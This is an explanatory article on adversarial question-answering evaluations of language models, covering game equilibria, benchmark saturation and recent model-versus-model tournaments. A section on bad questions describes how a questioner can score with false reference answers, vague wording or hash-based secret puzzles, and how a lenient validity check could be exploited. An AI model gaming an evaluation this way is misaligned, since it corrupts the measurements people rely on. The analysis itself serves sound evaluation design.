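# Adversarial question-answering evaluation: testing a system with a questioner rewarded for its wrong answers

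## What an adversarial question-answering game is

An adversarial question-answering evaluation is a test in which the questioner scores points when the system being tested answers wrongly. The system is now usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The questioner may be a person, a search program or another language model. Researchers run these tests to find errors that an ordinary exam would miss, and to compare systems whose scores on ordinary exams have become too high to distinguish them. The test is a game in the economist's sense because two parties choose moves and a fixed rule turns those moves into points.

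### One question from start to finish

A questioner poses questions to a system, called the answerer. With each question, the questioner supplies a reference answer, which counts as the correct one. A person or program must then confirm that the question has a single right answer and that the reference answer is that answer, a step called the validity check. A marker, also a person or program, compares the answerer's reply with the reference answer, and a scoring rule assigns points. A valid question that the answerer gets wrong is called a hit.

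Suppose a questioner is testing whether a model confuses units of time on other planets. It writes "How many days are there in a year on Mars?" and gives 669 as the reference answer. The validity check should reject this question because it doesn't specify which kind of day to count. Mars orbits the Sun in about 687 Earth days but only about 669 Martian days, because a Martian day is some forty minutes longer. The questioner then writes "How many Martian solar days, to the nearest whole number, does Mars take to orbit the Sun once?", which passes the check. The answerer, which sees the question but not the reference answer, replies 687. The marker finds that this differs from the reference answer, and the questioner is rewarded.

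Had the first version been accepted, the same reply of 687 would have counted as an error, although it correctly answers a reasonable reading of the question. For this reason, the scoring rule usually penalizes bad questions as well as rewarding hits. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a tournament in which language models question one another, the questioner loses a point for a rejected question and gains up to a point for a hit, while the answerer gains a point for a correct reply.

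### Three ways to examine a system

The usual way to test a language model is with a fixed benchmark, a set of questions and reference answers completed before its authors see the system. Every system gets the same questions, so scores are comparable and anyone can repeat the test. If the questions are a fair sample of a kind of task, the score also estimates how often the system succeeds at it. But a fixed benchmark can't follow up on a system's failures. As Chen and colleagues point out, its authors choose the questions before they have observed any of those failures, so a weakness that nobody anticipated is found only by chance, if at all.

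An average can also conceal how unevenly a system performs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, put elementary questions to 18 models. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, yet they succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question only 85.8% of the time on average. (The starting questions were ones that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so these figures do not describe easy questions in general.)

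A cooperative examiner, unlike an adversarial one, wants the pupil to succeed. In an oral exam, this examiner steers towards what the candidate knows. A user who rephrases a request until the reply is useful plays the same role. Such an examiner can show that a system has an ability, since a few good answers to hard questions are decent evidence of one, but gaps stay hidden because the examiner has no reason to look for them. *Functorial Language Games for Question Answering* (de Felice, Di Lavore and colleagues, 2020) defines the teacher and student mathematically. It starts with a teacher who is satisfied by correct answers, then reverses that condition to get the adversarial game.

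A questioner who gains from failure searches those gaps. A single wrong answer proves that a failure exists, and anyone can inspect the question that produced it, but it does not show how common such failures are. If a questioner tries a thousand questions and keeps the twenty that worked, the error rate on those twenty is 100%, whatever it may be in everyday use. If the questioner finds no failures, the system may have few weaknesses, or the questioner may not have been good at finding them.

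Some tests combine the designs. Humanity's Last Exam is a fixed benchmark to which nearly 1,000 experts contributed, but its organisers first tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. The University of Sydney (2026) reports that at the benchmark's release in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1%, and o1, then OpenAI's most powerful model, scored 8%. These scores are low partly because the organisers had already removed the questions that leading models could answer.

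### Why fixed tests wear out

The organisers built that exam because the older ones were no longer informative. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) note in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models now score above 90% on popular tests such as Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Questions that both models answer correctly don't help to compare them, so scores this high leave few questions that do. If one model misses four questions out of 200 and another misses six, a second run could easily reverse their order. Some of those misses may also be due to a wrong reference answer or ambiguous wording.

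Researchers call this saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models and their scores are near the highest yet observed. Its saturation index is S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the size of gap that chance alone would produce). When the gap is small relative to its standard error, R is near zero and S is near one. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the study classes as high saturation.

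The count of 29 calls for some caution because it depends on how the study computes noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, the study computes the noise as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For a test of 400 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, this gives an index of about 0.86, which is high. Using all 400 questions gives about 0.05, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number of questions for every benchmark, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation classes, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. The evidence for the ranking is therefore stronger than the evidence that half the benchmarks are saturated.

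Benchmarks become saturated partly because developers tune their models against well-known tests and published questions end up in training data. In the same study, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study was unlikely to detect one.

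Newer tests are also quickly becoming less useful. Models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond, a scientific reasoning test, from its combined index in September 2026 because models had saturated it. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined 1,000-question version, on which the best model scored 68%. It also cut a set of 70 research-level physics questions to 40 by removing those that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. An adversarial questioner routinely does the same, dropping questions that no longer produce errors and looking for ones that do.

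Saturation can be good news, since a system that has mastered a task should score near the top of a sound test of it. But a saturated score cannot show whether the remaining differences between systems matter.

### The contest of 1535

Mathematicians in Renaissance Italy had similar difficulty ranking the best among themselves, so they had rivals set problems for each other. Recent work most often cites the contest between Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia in Venice.

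Fior knew a secret method for solving one type of cubic equation, x³ + px = q in modern notation. His teacher, Scipione dal Ferro, had discovered it and passed it on to him from his deathbed, according to the University of St Andrews' *Niccolò Tartaglia*. Fior challenged Tartaglia to a contest in which each man wrote thirty problems and left them under seal with a notary, Iacomo Zambelli. Whoever solved more of the other's problems within forty or fifty days would win. The loser also owed a lavish tavern dinner for each problem he had failed to solve, according to History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*.

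All thirty of Fior's problems required solving the one kind of cubic equation he could solve. The University of St Andrews' *Tartaglia versus Cardan* reproduces several. In one, the solver must find a number that equals 6 when added to its cube root. In another, a man sells a sapphire for 500 ducats and makes a profit equal to the cube root of his capital. In a third, a tree 12 braccia high (a braccio was about an arm's length) breaks so that the standing part is the cube root of the part cut away. If x is the cube root in each problem, the equations are x³ + x = 6, x³ + x = 500 and x³ + x = 12.

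Fior's bet was reasonable, since a respected treatise held that no general rule for such equations could exist. But Tartaglia found the rule on 12 February 1535 and solved all thirty problems in about two hours. Fior solved none of Tartaglia's problems, which were all of different kinds. Much of this account, including the two hours, relies on Tartaglia's own word.

Sources disagree about when Tartaglia discovered the rule. Katscher (2011), in *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation*, dates the discovery to eight days before the deadline for submitting solutions. Tartaglia himself dates it to eight days before the sealed problems were collected, which fits better with History News Network's deposit date of 22 February. If his account is right, he had the rule before Fior's questions were officially part of the contest.

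To keep the problems valid, custom required that a contestant not pose a problem he could not solve himself, and the two sides argued out any dispute in public before judges. This check depended on honour and sometimes failed. Tartaglia's acquaintance Zuanne da Coi had challenged him a few years earlier with problems that da Coi could not solve. After a later contest, in 1548, Tartaglia accused his opponents of doing the same and called it "very shameful".

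Recent evaluations deliberately copy several of these features. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) identify three: spectators could confirm a solution without following the reasoning behind it, proposers could make the problems as hard as they could manage, and stock problems were useless against an opponent who knew the literature. They also enforce the rule of honour by making a model lose the round if its own solution to its puzzle fails. In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) even keep the number of problems, with each of their 19 models writing thirty and attempting everyone else's. Instead of a public debate, a further model checks a problem when any solver's answer differs from the reference answer.

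Henniger and Poesia conclude that such a contest cannot saturate, because a stronger entrant can always pose something harder. That holds in principle, but any given contest is limited by what the questioner can pose and solve, and Fior's limit was a single equation. Henniger and Poesia drop the rule that all questions are sealed in advance, so their models can adjust after seeing the outcome of earlier rounds. Fior could not switch topic once Zambelli held his list.

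### The game-theory terms

A payoff is the number the rules assign a player at the end of the game, such as one point to the questioner for a hit. A best response is the move that earns a player the most given what the other player does, such as paper against rock. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss, as in a one-euro bet between friends. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Two oncoming drivers who both keep to the right are in equilibrium, since either would do worse by moving to the left while the other kept right. A mixed strategy picks among moves at random with set probabilities, such as one third each for rock, paper and scissors.

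For example, suppose an answerer has time to revise either algebra or geometry before a one-question exam. The questioner chooses which subject to ask about, and the answerer gets the question right only if it revised that subject. The questioner scores 1 and the answerer −1 for a wrong answer, and the scores are reversed for a right one. If the answerer is sure to revise algebra, the questioner's best response is to ask about geometry. But then the answerer does better to revise geometry, after which the questioner does better to ask about algebra, and so on. One of them can always do better by switching, so no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium.

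The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each side chooses its subject at random. If the questioner asks algebra with probability p and geometry otherwise, an answerer who studies algebra is right with probability p, and one who studies geometry is right with probability 1 − p. The answerer will choose the subject with the higher probability, so the questioner sets p to one half to make that probability as low as possible. By the same reasoning, the answerer studies each subject half the time. Half the answers are then wrong, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Fior, in effect, asked algebra with probability one. Once Tartaglia took seriously the report that Fior knew a rule for the cubic, his best response was to put his other work aside and find the rule.

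The error rate of one half depends on the questioner as well as the answerer. The same answerer would make no mistakes if it knew that the questioner always asked algebra.

Evaluations used in practice are often not quite zero-sum. Under the scoring that Chen and colleagues use, the questioner loses a point for each rejected question and nobody else gains it, so a questioner can fall behind by asking careless questions even if the answerer never gets to reply.

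## What changes when the questioner is rewarded for wrong answers

In the game that de Felice and colleagues define, the questioner picks from a list of questions that each come with a correct answer, so it cannot ask a careless question. This is a strong assumption, but it isolates the effect of the reward. With the same questions, answers and marker, the exam is cooperative or adversarial depending only on whether the questioner is rewarded for right or wrong answers.

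### An exam in four pieces

The game has the questioner (now called the teacher), answerer (the student) and marker described earlier. It adds a corpus, which supplies the facts for the questions, and the marker assigns the payoffs. De Felice set the game out again two years later in his doctoral thesis, *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022).

Each piece is an "open game", a part of a game with loose ends where other parts can attach. The approach builds on *Towards Functorial Language-Games*, in which Hedges and Lewis (2018) use the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls out for stones and an assistant who fetches them. They model the order "Bring large slabs" as an open game with one player, the builder. Its most important component is a rule that picks out the orders that would satisfy the builder, given a function k from orders to actions.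 Here k stands for everything that happens after the order, including what the assistant does. An order o satisfies the builder if k(o) is the act of bringing a large slab.

De Felice and colleagues treat questions such as "Who invented truth tables?" in the same way. The function k maps a question to the student's answer. If q is the question and a is the right answer, the original condition is k(q) = a, so a right answer satisfies the teacher. The reversed condition is k(q) ≠ a.

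Rewarding a teacher for a student's wrong answers instead of right ones matters only if the teacher can choose what to ask. A cooperative teacher will ask about truth tables if the student has read about them, while an adversarial teacher will ask about them only if the student has not.

### Three possible outcomes

De Felice simplifies the adversarial game to work out its equilibria. The corpus becomes a numbered list of yes/no questions with their answers, (q₀, a₀) to (qₙ, aₙ), and the teacher's strategy is a number on the list. The student's strategy is a policy σ, which fixes an answer σ(q) to every question in advance. In the thesis, a policy resembles a database that links each word to a table of facts and computes the answer from the grammar of the question.

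The student may be limited to some of the conceivable policies. Without this limit there would be little to analyse, because a student who could set each answer separately could get them all right. Answers drawn from a database depend on one another, so a change that corrects one may make another wrong.

The set of Nash equilibria is

E = {(j, σ) : j ∈ argmaxᵢ [aᵢ ≠ σ(qᵢ)] and σ ∈ argmax_σ′ [aⱼ = σ′(qⱼ)]}.

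A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and argmax means the choices that maximize the bracket. Question j, chosen by the teacher, and policy σ, chosen by the student, form an equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own choice.

The thesis describes the marker's payoffs in two ways that conflict. In the prose, the teacher's payoff is the distance between the two answers and the student's payoff is the opposite. The printed rule gives −d to the teacher and d to the student. If d were a distance, this would reward the teacher for right answers and the student for wrong ones. But in the yes/no game d is an equality test, which is 1 when the answers agree and 0 when they differ. With that reading the printed signs are correct and agree with the formula for E. (The 2020 paper also has a misprint in the second half of the formula,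 where the maximum runs over the teacher's strategies instead of the student's. The thesis corrects it.)

If a policy σ gets question j wrong, the teacher already has the highest possible payoff and no reason to change the question. The student would switch to any policy that gets j right, so the pair (j, σ) is an equilibrium exactly when no such policy exists. If σ gets j right, the student has no reason to change policy, but the teacher would switch to any question that σ gets wrong. The pair is then an equilibrium exactly when σ gets every question right.

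An equilibrium in fixed strategies exists if the list contains a question that none of the student's policies can answer correctly, because the teacher can ask it and win whichever policy the student uses. An equilibrium also exists if the student has a policy that answers every question on the list correctly, since the student can then win whatever the teacher asks. These two conditions can't both hold.

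In the remaining case, every question has some policy that answers it correctly, but every policy fails on some question, so no equilibrium in fixed strategies exists. Suppose the list contains "Do banks lend money?" and "Do banks line rivers?", both with the answer yes. The student has two policies, each of which gives the word "bank" only one meaning. The financial policy gets the first question right and the second wrong, and the river policy does the reverse. Whatever question and policy are chosen, either the questioner can do better by switching questions or the student can do better by switching policies.

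De Felice compares this to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other if they differ. He adds that mixed strategies, in which players choose their moves at random with set probabilities, would solve the problem. The original definition of an open game did not allow for them, but Ghani, Kupke and colleagues had extended it in *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (2020). They kept the moves and payoffs and changed only the rule for which strategies are optimal. Their method gives the textbook solution to matching pennies, in which both players show each side half the time. As they note, John Nash had already proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

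In the bank example, the student therefore errs half the time. Without mixing, the equilibrium error rate in this yes/no game can only be 0% or 100%.

### Two questions and two policies

A language model is often right on some attempts at a question and wrong on others, so a more realistic example has error rates in place of plain hits and misses. Suppose an answerer can use either of two policies, perhaps two sets of instructions for the same model, and the questioner can ask either of two questions. These are made-up error rates for each combination:

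| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 10% | 60% |
| Question B | 50% | 20% |

If both players want right answers, each tries to minimize the error rate. Question A with policy 1 is an equilibrium, with 10% errors, because switching to question B would raise the rate to 50% and switching to policy 2 would raise it to 60%. Question B with policy 2 is also an equilibrium, with 20% errors, because switching to question A would raise the rate to 60% and switching to policy 1 would raise it to 50%. The other two combinations are not equilibria, since either player could reduce the errors by switching.

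Both players would prefer 10% over 20%, but they can get stuck at 20% because neither can improve the result alone. A cooperative exam can therefore understate the answerer's ability, even though both players want the answerer to succeed.

If the questioner is instead rewarded for wrong answers, it benefits from a higher error rate. Starting again from question A and policy 1, the questioner switches to B, which raises the rate from 10% to 50%. The answerer then switches to policy 2, which lowers it to 20%. The questioner returns to A, which raises it to 60%, and the answerer returns to policy 1, which brings it back to 10%. In every combination, one of them can do better by switching, so none is an equilibrium.

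To find the mixed equilibrium, let p be the probability that the questioner asks A. The expected error rates, in percent, are then

- policy 1: 10p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 40p
- policy 2: 60p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 40p.

As before, the questioner does best by making the two error rates equal. Setting 50 − 40p = 20 + 40p gives p = 30/80 = 0.375, and both rates are then 35%. If the questioner asked A half the time instead, the error rate under policy 1 would be only 30%.

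The same method gives the answerer's mixture. If the answerer uses policy 1 with probability r, the error rate is 10r + 60(1 − r) = 60 − 50r on question A and 50r + 20(1 − r) = 20 + 30r on question B. These are equal when r = 40/80 = 0.5, and the rate is again 35%. The questioner can guarantee at least 35% errors and the answerer can guarantee no more than 35%, so neither gains by changing only its own mixture.

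The questioner asks B more often, with probability 0.625, even though the highest error rate in the table is on A. Choosing the right policy gains the answerer 50 points on A but only 30 on B, so if the questioner asked A any more often, the answerer would always use policy 1.

The same pair of mixtures is also an equilibrium of the cooperative game. When a player gets the same result from both its choices, it has no reason to change, whether errors raise or lower its payoff. So the cooperative game has equilibria with error rates of 10%, 20% and 35%, and its rules don't determine which one the players reach. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same expected payoff, so the adversarial game has only one equilibrium error rate. This is an advantage for measurement, provided the players reach an equilibrium.

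When de Felice presented the work in July 2020, Jules Hedges objected in the discussion thread, Perrone's *July 10* (2020), that Nash equilibria leave out how people actually play, and that any useful application would need a theory of play. De Felice agreed that such a theory would help, but replied that an equilibrium still shows where the game goes in the long run.

De Felice's reply holds for only some ways of playing. Players who merely respond to each other's last move will repeat the cycle above forever, and the questioner will ask A half the time instead of 37.5% of the time. Players who keep their regret low do better, where regret is the gap between what a player earned and what its best single choice would have earned in hindsight. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes the standard result that if both players' regret per round shrinks towards zero in a zero-sum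 game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, though their strategies in any particular round may not.

### Testing a model that can't change its policy

Most evaluations test a model that is already trained and does not change between the question and the reply, so the answerer has no choice of policy. The second half of the equilibrium condition therefore does not apply, and the questioner only has to find the question with the highest error rate.

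In the example, an adversarial questioner facing policy 1 always asks B and gets 50% errors. Facing policy 2, it asks A and gets 60%. Both figures are well above the equilibrium rate of 35% because the answerer can no longer adjust its policy in response. A cooperative questioner facing policy 1 would ask A and report 10%, and a fixed benchmark that asked each question equally often would report 30%. For policy 1, the 10%, 30% and 50% figures are all accurate measurements of the same system, and they differ because the questions were chosen differently.

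A fixed policy may itself be random. Suppose the company sends each request to policy 1 or policy 2 by coin toss. The error rate is then 35% on both questions, and the questioner gains nothing by choosing between them. This protection works only if the questioner can't tell which policy will reply. If it could, it would choose the question that policy gets wrong more often, and the average error rate would rise to 55%.

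Developers eventually change their models, often in response to the failures that questioners report. In the example, a developer who learns of the errors on B might replace policy 1 with policy 2, and the questioner would then find the errors on A in the next round. Because the questioner moves last in each round, it keeps finding error rates of 50% or 60%. Judged by the worst-case figure alone, the model would seem slightly worse after the update, but the update was a large improvement for users who mostly ask question B.

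With more than two questions, the adversarial questioner may ignore most of the list. For example, both policies might err 30% of the time on a third question, C. When the answerer mixes its policies evenly, A and B each produce 35% errors and C only 30%, so the questioner never asks C and the answerer's weakness on it goes unreported.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues saw an advantage in this selectivity. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging, which evaluates AI systems by finding an equilibrium between a player who chooses systems and a player who chooses tasks. Its results do not change when someone adds easy or redundant tasks. If a benchmark contained nine copies of question A and one of question B, the average error rate would fall from 30% to 14% for policy 1 and rise from 40% to 56% for policy 2. The equilibrium error rate would stay at 35%, because the questioner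 would divide the 37.5% probability it gives question A among the nine copies.

When an adversary chooses the tasks, a ranking can depend on very few of them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied Nash averaging to a comparison of seven prompts. The player choosing tasks used only two of them, with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44. The prompt that beat each of the other six in head-to-head comparisons over all the tasks was ranked last. Choosing tasks adversarially is a reasonable way to test a system under unfavorable conditions, but it is a poor way to determine which system is better on most tasks.

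More recent work keeps the adversarial task player but compares results differently. In a test on Atari video games, *Nash without Numbers* (2026) replaces each program's raw score on a game with one of four grades, based on the score's quartile.

### When both players gain from agreement

Cooperative games have also had a practical use in question answering. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used one to reconcile two ways of getting an answer from a language model. One can ask the model for an answer, or ask it whether a proposed answer is correct. The two methods often gave conflicting results with the models of the time, which would reject an answer they had just produced.

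The game has a generator and a discriminator, both based on the same language model. A fair coin first picks the label "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees it. The generator then chooses one of a fixed set of candidate answers. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the label. Both players receive 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected payoff to each is

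½ Σᵥ Σᵧ G(y | v) D(v | y),

where v is the label, y is the answer, G(y | v) is the probability that the generator chooses y when it sees v, and D(v | y) is the probability that the discriminator guesses v when it sees y.

This payoff doesn't depend on the truth. Jacob and colleagues use the question of where Barack Obama was born. Suppose the generator always sends "Honolulu" for "correct" and "Nairobi" for "incorrect", and the discriminator reads them that way. Both players earn 1 every time. If they swap the two cities, they still earn 1 every time. This is also an equilibrium, even though they now agree on a false answer.

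Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024), in *Truth or Deceit?*, counted the equilibria in a variant where both players rank n candidate answers and earn 1 only if their rankings are identical. Any shared ranking is an equilibrium because a player who changes theirs alone earns nothing, but a pair of different rankings is not, because either player could gain by copying the other. This gives n! equilibria in fixed rankings, or 24 for four candidates, and in many of them the players agree on a bad answer.

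To steer the players towards the truth, Jacob and colleagues reduce each player's payoff more the further its strategy moves from the language model's original behaviour. The players then tend to agree on answers close to those the model originally favoured. This helps if the original answers are roughly right, but offers little protection if they are wrong in the same way for both players.

The method did well on models from 2023, though its benefit was uneven. On the harder part of a school science test, it raised the accuracy of Meta's small LLaMA-7B model from 47.3% to 58.3% when the discriminator's final strategy chose the answer. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters to LLaMA-7B's 7 billion, had scored 53.0%. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless replies, the larger LLaMA-13B scored 61.1% with the method and 69.2% with the original discriminator alone.

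Games of agreement always have an equilibrium in fixed strategies if the number of moves is finite, because neither player can improve on the combination with the highest shared payoff. A related argument applies to the text-revision method in *Nash Equilibrium Text* (Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which treats each position in a sentence as a player that picks the most probable token given all the others. Any change that improves one player's payoff also makes the whole text more probable, so the revisions cannot cycle. In one example, the method changed "The city of Barcelona is the capital of Spain" to name Madrid, which made the text 1.26 times as probable. Jafari and colleagues warn that a more probable text is not always more accurate.

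In the reversed exam, one player's improvement is the other's loss, which is why the players could cycle endlessly in the example with questions A and B. But their opposed interests also give them no reason to agree on a false answer, because the teacher would lose by accepting a wrong answer as right.

### What the teacher is not allowed to do

The teacher could, however, gain by marking a right answer wrong. De Felice prevents this by having the teacher pick questions from the list, where the reference answers are true, and by having a neutral marker compare the answers. The list must also be consistent. If it contained the same question twice, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, every policy would fail on one of the two entries. Even a student who knew everything else would be wrong half the time at the mixed equilibrium, because the teacher could choose between the two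 entries at random.

Similar assumptions appear in other question games. In *Game of Thought* (2026), an adversarial version of Twenty Questions, one player secretly chooses an item and the other tries to identify it in as few questions as possible. The first player may choose a difficult item but may not lie about it afterwards. Without that rule, the questioner might never be able to identify the item.

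Even an honest teacher would struggle to supply a reference answer for many questions. Historians have credited truth tables to Charles Peirce, Emil Post and Wittgenstein, among others, so "Who invented truth tables?" may have several defensible answers. An equality test would accept only one of them. It would also treat all wrong answers alike, so the teacher would gain as much from a date that was off by a year as from one off by a century. A payoff based on distance would give the teacher a reason to look for larger errors.

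Evaluations of language models often let the questioner write its own material. In *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), the answerer loses a point to the questioner for a wrong answer and takes one from it for a right answer, much as in de Felice's game, but the questioner supplies both the question and the reference answer. If nobody checks these, the questioner can pair an easy question with a false reference answer. An answerer that replies truthfully will then lose, so the question is in effect unanswerable and the questioner wins whatever the answerer knows.

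## Keeping the questioner from winning with bad questions

A questioner can benefit from a false reference answer without being dishonest, because anyone who writes hard questions will sometimes get the answers wrong. If the reward depends only on the system's answer being marked wrong, the questioner earns as much for such a mistake as for exposing a real error. The questioner also earns it for ambiguous questions and for puzzles that are hard only because they depend on information the questioner keeps secret.

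### False answers, vague wording and secrets

Xu and colleagues report a false reference answer in MathDuels, their tournament of mathematics problems. The model Kimi K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two members that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11, and gave 199 as the answer. The correct answer is 98. If the numbers are hours on a clock face, any two chosen hours must be at least three hours apart, so there is one way to choose no hours, 12 ways to choose one, 42 to choose two, 40 to choose three and 3 to choose four. Most of the other models answered 98. Marking against the reference answer would have failed all of them and recorded a fairly easy counting problem as one of the hardest in the tournament, but the model that checks disputed problems in MathDuels corrected the answer.

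When Chen and colleagues reviewed the questions that judges had rejected in LivingArena, they found some vague ones about computer code whose output depended on a language or library version that the questioner hadn't specified. To illustrate, print(7/2) displays 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3, so a questioner with 3 as its reference answer would score against every answerer that assumed the newer version. In other cases, the questioner noticed a flaw while checking its work and corrected its reasoning, but submitted the faulty question unchanged.

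Questions that rely on a secret known only to the questioner are harder to screen out. A hash function quickly turns any text into a string of fixed length, but for a good one nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. A questioner can pick a random phrase, compute its hash, and ask for an input that produces that hash. The question is precise and anyone can confirm the reference answer, so it would pass an ordinary validity check. But a wrong reply isn't evidence of weak reasoning, because the answerer could only have guessed.

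Henniger and Poesia report that many puzzles involve hashing, including 48.3% of those written by GPT-5.4. They don't separate puzzles that depend on a random secret from those where a solver could work out or recall the input. One example could be solved by recall. GPT-5.5 asked for the number that completes the first block of the Bitcoin ledger, and Claude Opus 4.7 supplied it from memory. GPT-5.4 wrote a puzzle closer to a pure secret, which amounted to finding a factor of a large number. It knew the intended factor in advance, the famous prime 2¹²⁷ − 1. Grok 4.20 failed to find it, though a solver that thought of trying famous primes could have succeeded.

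### What a bad question costs

Evaluations differ in how heavily they penalize the questioner for a bad question. The table compares four evaluations mentioned earlier with a fifth, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, designed it for problems whose answers nobody can look up.

| Evaluation | Invalid question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
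|---|---|---|---|
| The Token Games, Henniger and Poesia | 0, and the opponent gains 1 | 0 | +1 |
| LivingArena, Chen and colleagues | −1 | 0 | +1, or less for repeated hits in one subject |
| Squid Game, "marbles" level, *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* | No separate rule | −1 | +1 |
| MathDuels, Xu and colleagues | Dropped without penalty | Lowers the questioner's rating | Raises the questioner's rating |
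| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, Marro and colleagues | Dropped without penalty, with up to five attempts | Counts as a loss | Counts as a win |

In the first eight of LivingArena's ten rounds, the third hit in a subject earns 0.5 and later ones earn 0.2, which discourages a questioner from repeatedly exploiting one weakness. In MathDuels, a sound problem with a false reference answer stays in the tournament, but its author's credit can't exceed the average difficulty of the problems the author answered correctly.

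A penalty for rejected questions changes which questions are worth asking. Suppose the questioner gains 1 point for a hit, loses 1 for a rejected question, and gets nothing when the system answers correctly. If h is the share of its proposals that become hits and r is the share that the validity check rejects, its average score per proposal is h − r. Switching to a harder kind of question raises this average only if the hit rate rises by more than the rejection rate.

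Harder questions often fail this test because a rejected question can't become a hit. If e is the answerer's error rate on valid questions, then h = (1 − r)e. If the check rejects 5% of a questioner's safe questions and the answerer gets 10% of the rest wrong, the hit rate is 9.5% and the average payoff is 0.095 − 0.05 = 0.045. If the check rejects 30% of its harder questions and the answerer gets 40% of the rest wrong, the hit rate is 28% and the average payoff is 0.28 − 0.30 = −0.02. Although the error rate on valid questions is four times as high, the questioner would do better with questions so easy that their payoff is always 0. The error rate would have to reach about 49% for the harder questions to match the average payoff of the safe ones.

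The same condition applies in The Token Games, where a point for the opponent changes the lead as much as losing a point would. Many models take bad risks under both rules. Seven of the ten models in LivingArena averaged below zero as questioners. In The Token Games, ten of the 18 models gave away more points through invalid puzzles than they won with valid ones, according to the published counts.

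If the rules drop invalid questions without a penalty, only e should affect the questioner's choice, and the harder questions in the example become the better option. With five attempts, a 30% rejection rate leaves only a 0.2% chance of having no valid question. Unpenalized attempts also magnify any weakness in the check. If it misses one bad question in twenty, a questioner that submits only bad questions has a 23% chance of getting at least one of five past it. There is little sign that models exploit this. Xu and colleagues excluded only 11 of 570 problems, but their models wrote all the problems before seeing any results, so they could not learn what the rules would allow.

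The Squid Game formula lets a questioner benefit from false reference answers unless the judges intervene, but the results suggest that questioners did not often use this tactic. Almost all the models succeeded more often when answering than when asking, which would be unlikely if questioners had routinely attached false answers to easy questions.

### Checking by running code

All these penalties depend on someone recognizing a bad question. LivingArena uses a panel of three language models to do this, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically audited the panel's decisions. A computer can check a question more reliably if the question is a program.

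The Token Games uses programming puzzles, a format that Schuster and colleagues proposed in 2021. A puzzle is a short program that takes an input and returns true or false, and the solver must find an input for which it returns true. For one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that returns true for a number between 10¹⁸ and 10⁶⁰ if it is both a perfect square and a triangular number, meaning a sum of the form 1 + 2 + 3 + … + n. The number 36 is both 6² and the sum of the numbers from 1 to 8, but such numbers are very rare. The program can check a candidate almost instantly, but its code doesn't show how to find one. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 2,507,180,834,294,496,361.

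A duel has 14 rounds, and the two models take turns as proposer (the questioner) and solver (the answerer). Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer looks at the earlier puzzles and their outcomes, then submits a new puzzle with a sample solution.
2. A computer runs the puzzle on the sample solution. If the program returns false, crashes or takes too long, the solver gets a point and the round ends.
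3. Otherwise the solver receives the puzzle, without the sample solution or the proposer's notes, and submits an input of its own.
4. The computer runs the puzzle on that input. If the program returns true, nobody scores. If not, the proposer gets a point.

The model with more points at the end wins the duel.

This procedure deals with both false reference answers and vague wording. Any input that satisfies the program counts as a solution, even if it differs from the proposer's. Claude Opus 4.8's sample solution to the puzzle above was a much larger number than GPT-5.4's, but both were valid. In another round, DeepSeek V3.2 built a puzzle on the arithmetic of RSA encryption with 233341700023 as the intended solution, and GPT-5.5 found that 1 also worked. The procedure also catches puzzles that have no solution. Grok 4.20 wrote a puzzle that required a number equal to zero whose reciprocal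 is negative, and gave −0.0 as its solution. Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, 1 divided by −0.0 is minus infinity, but Python raises an error on division by zero, so no input could work and Grok lost the point.

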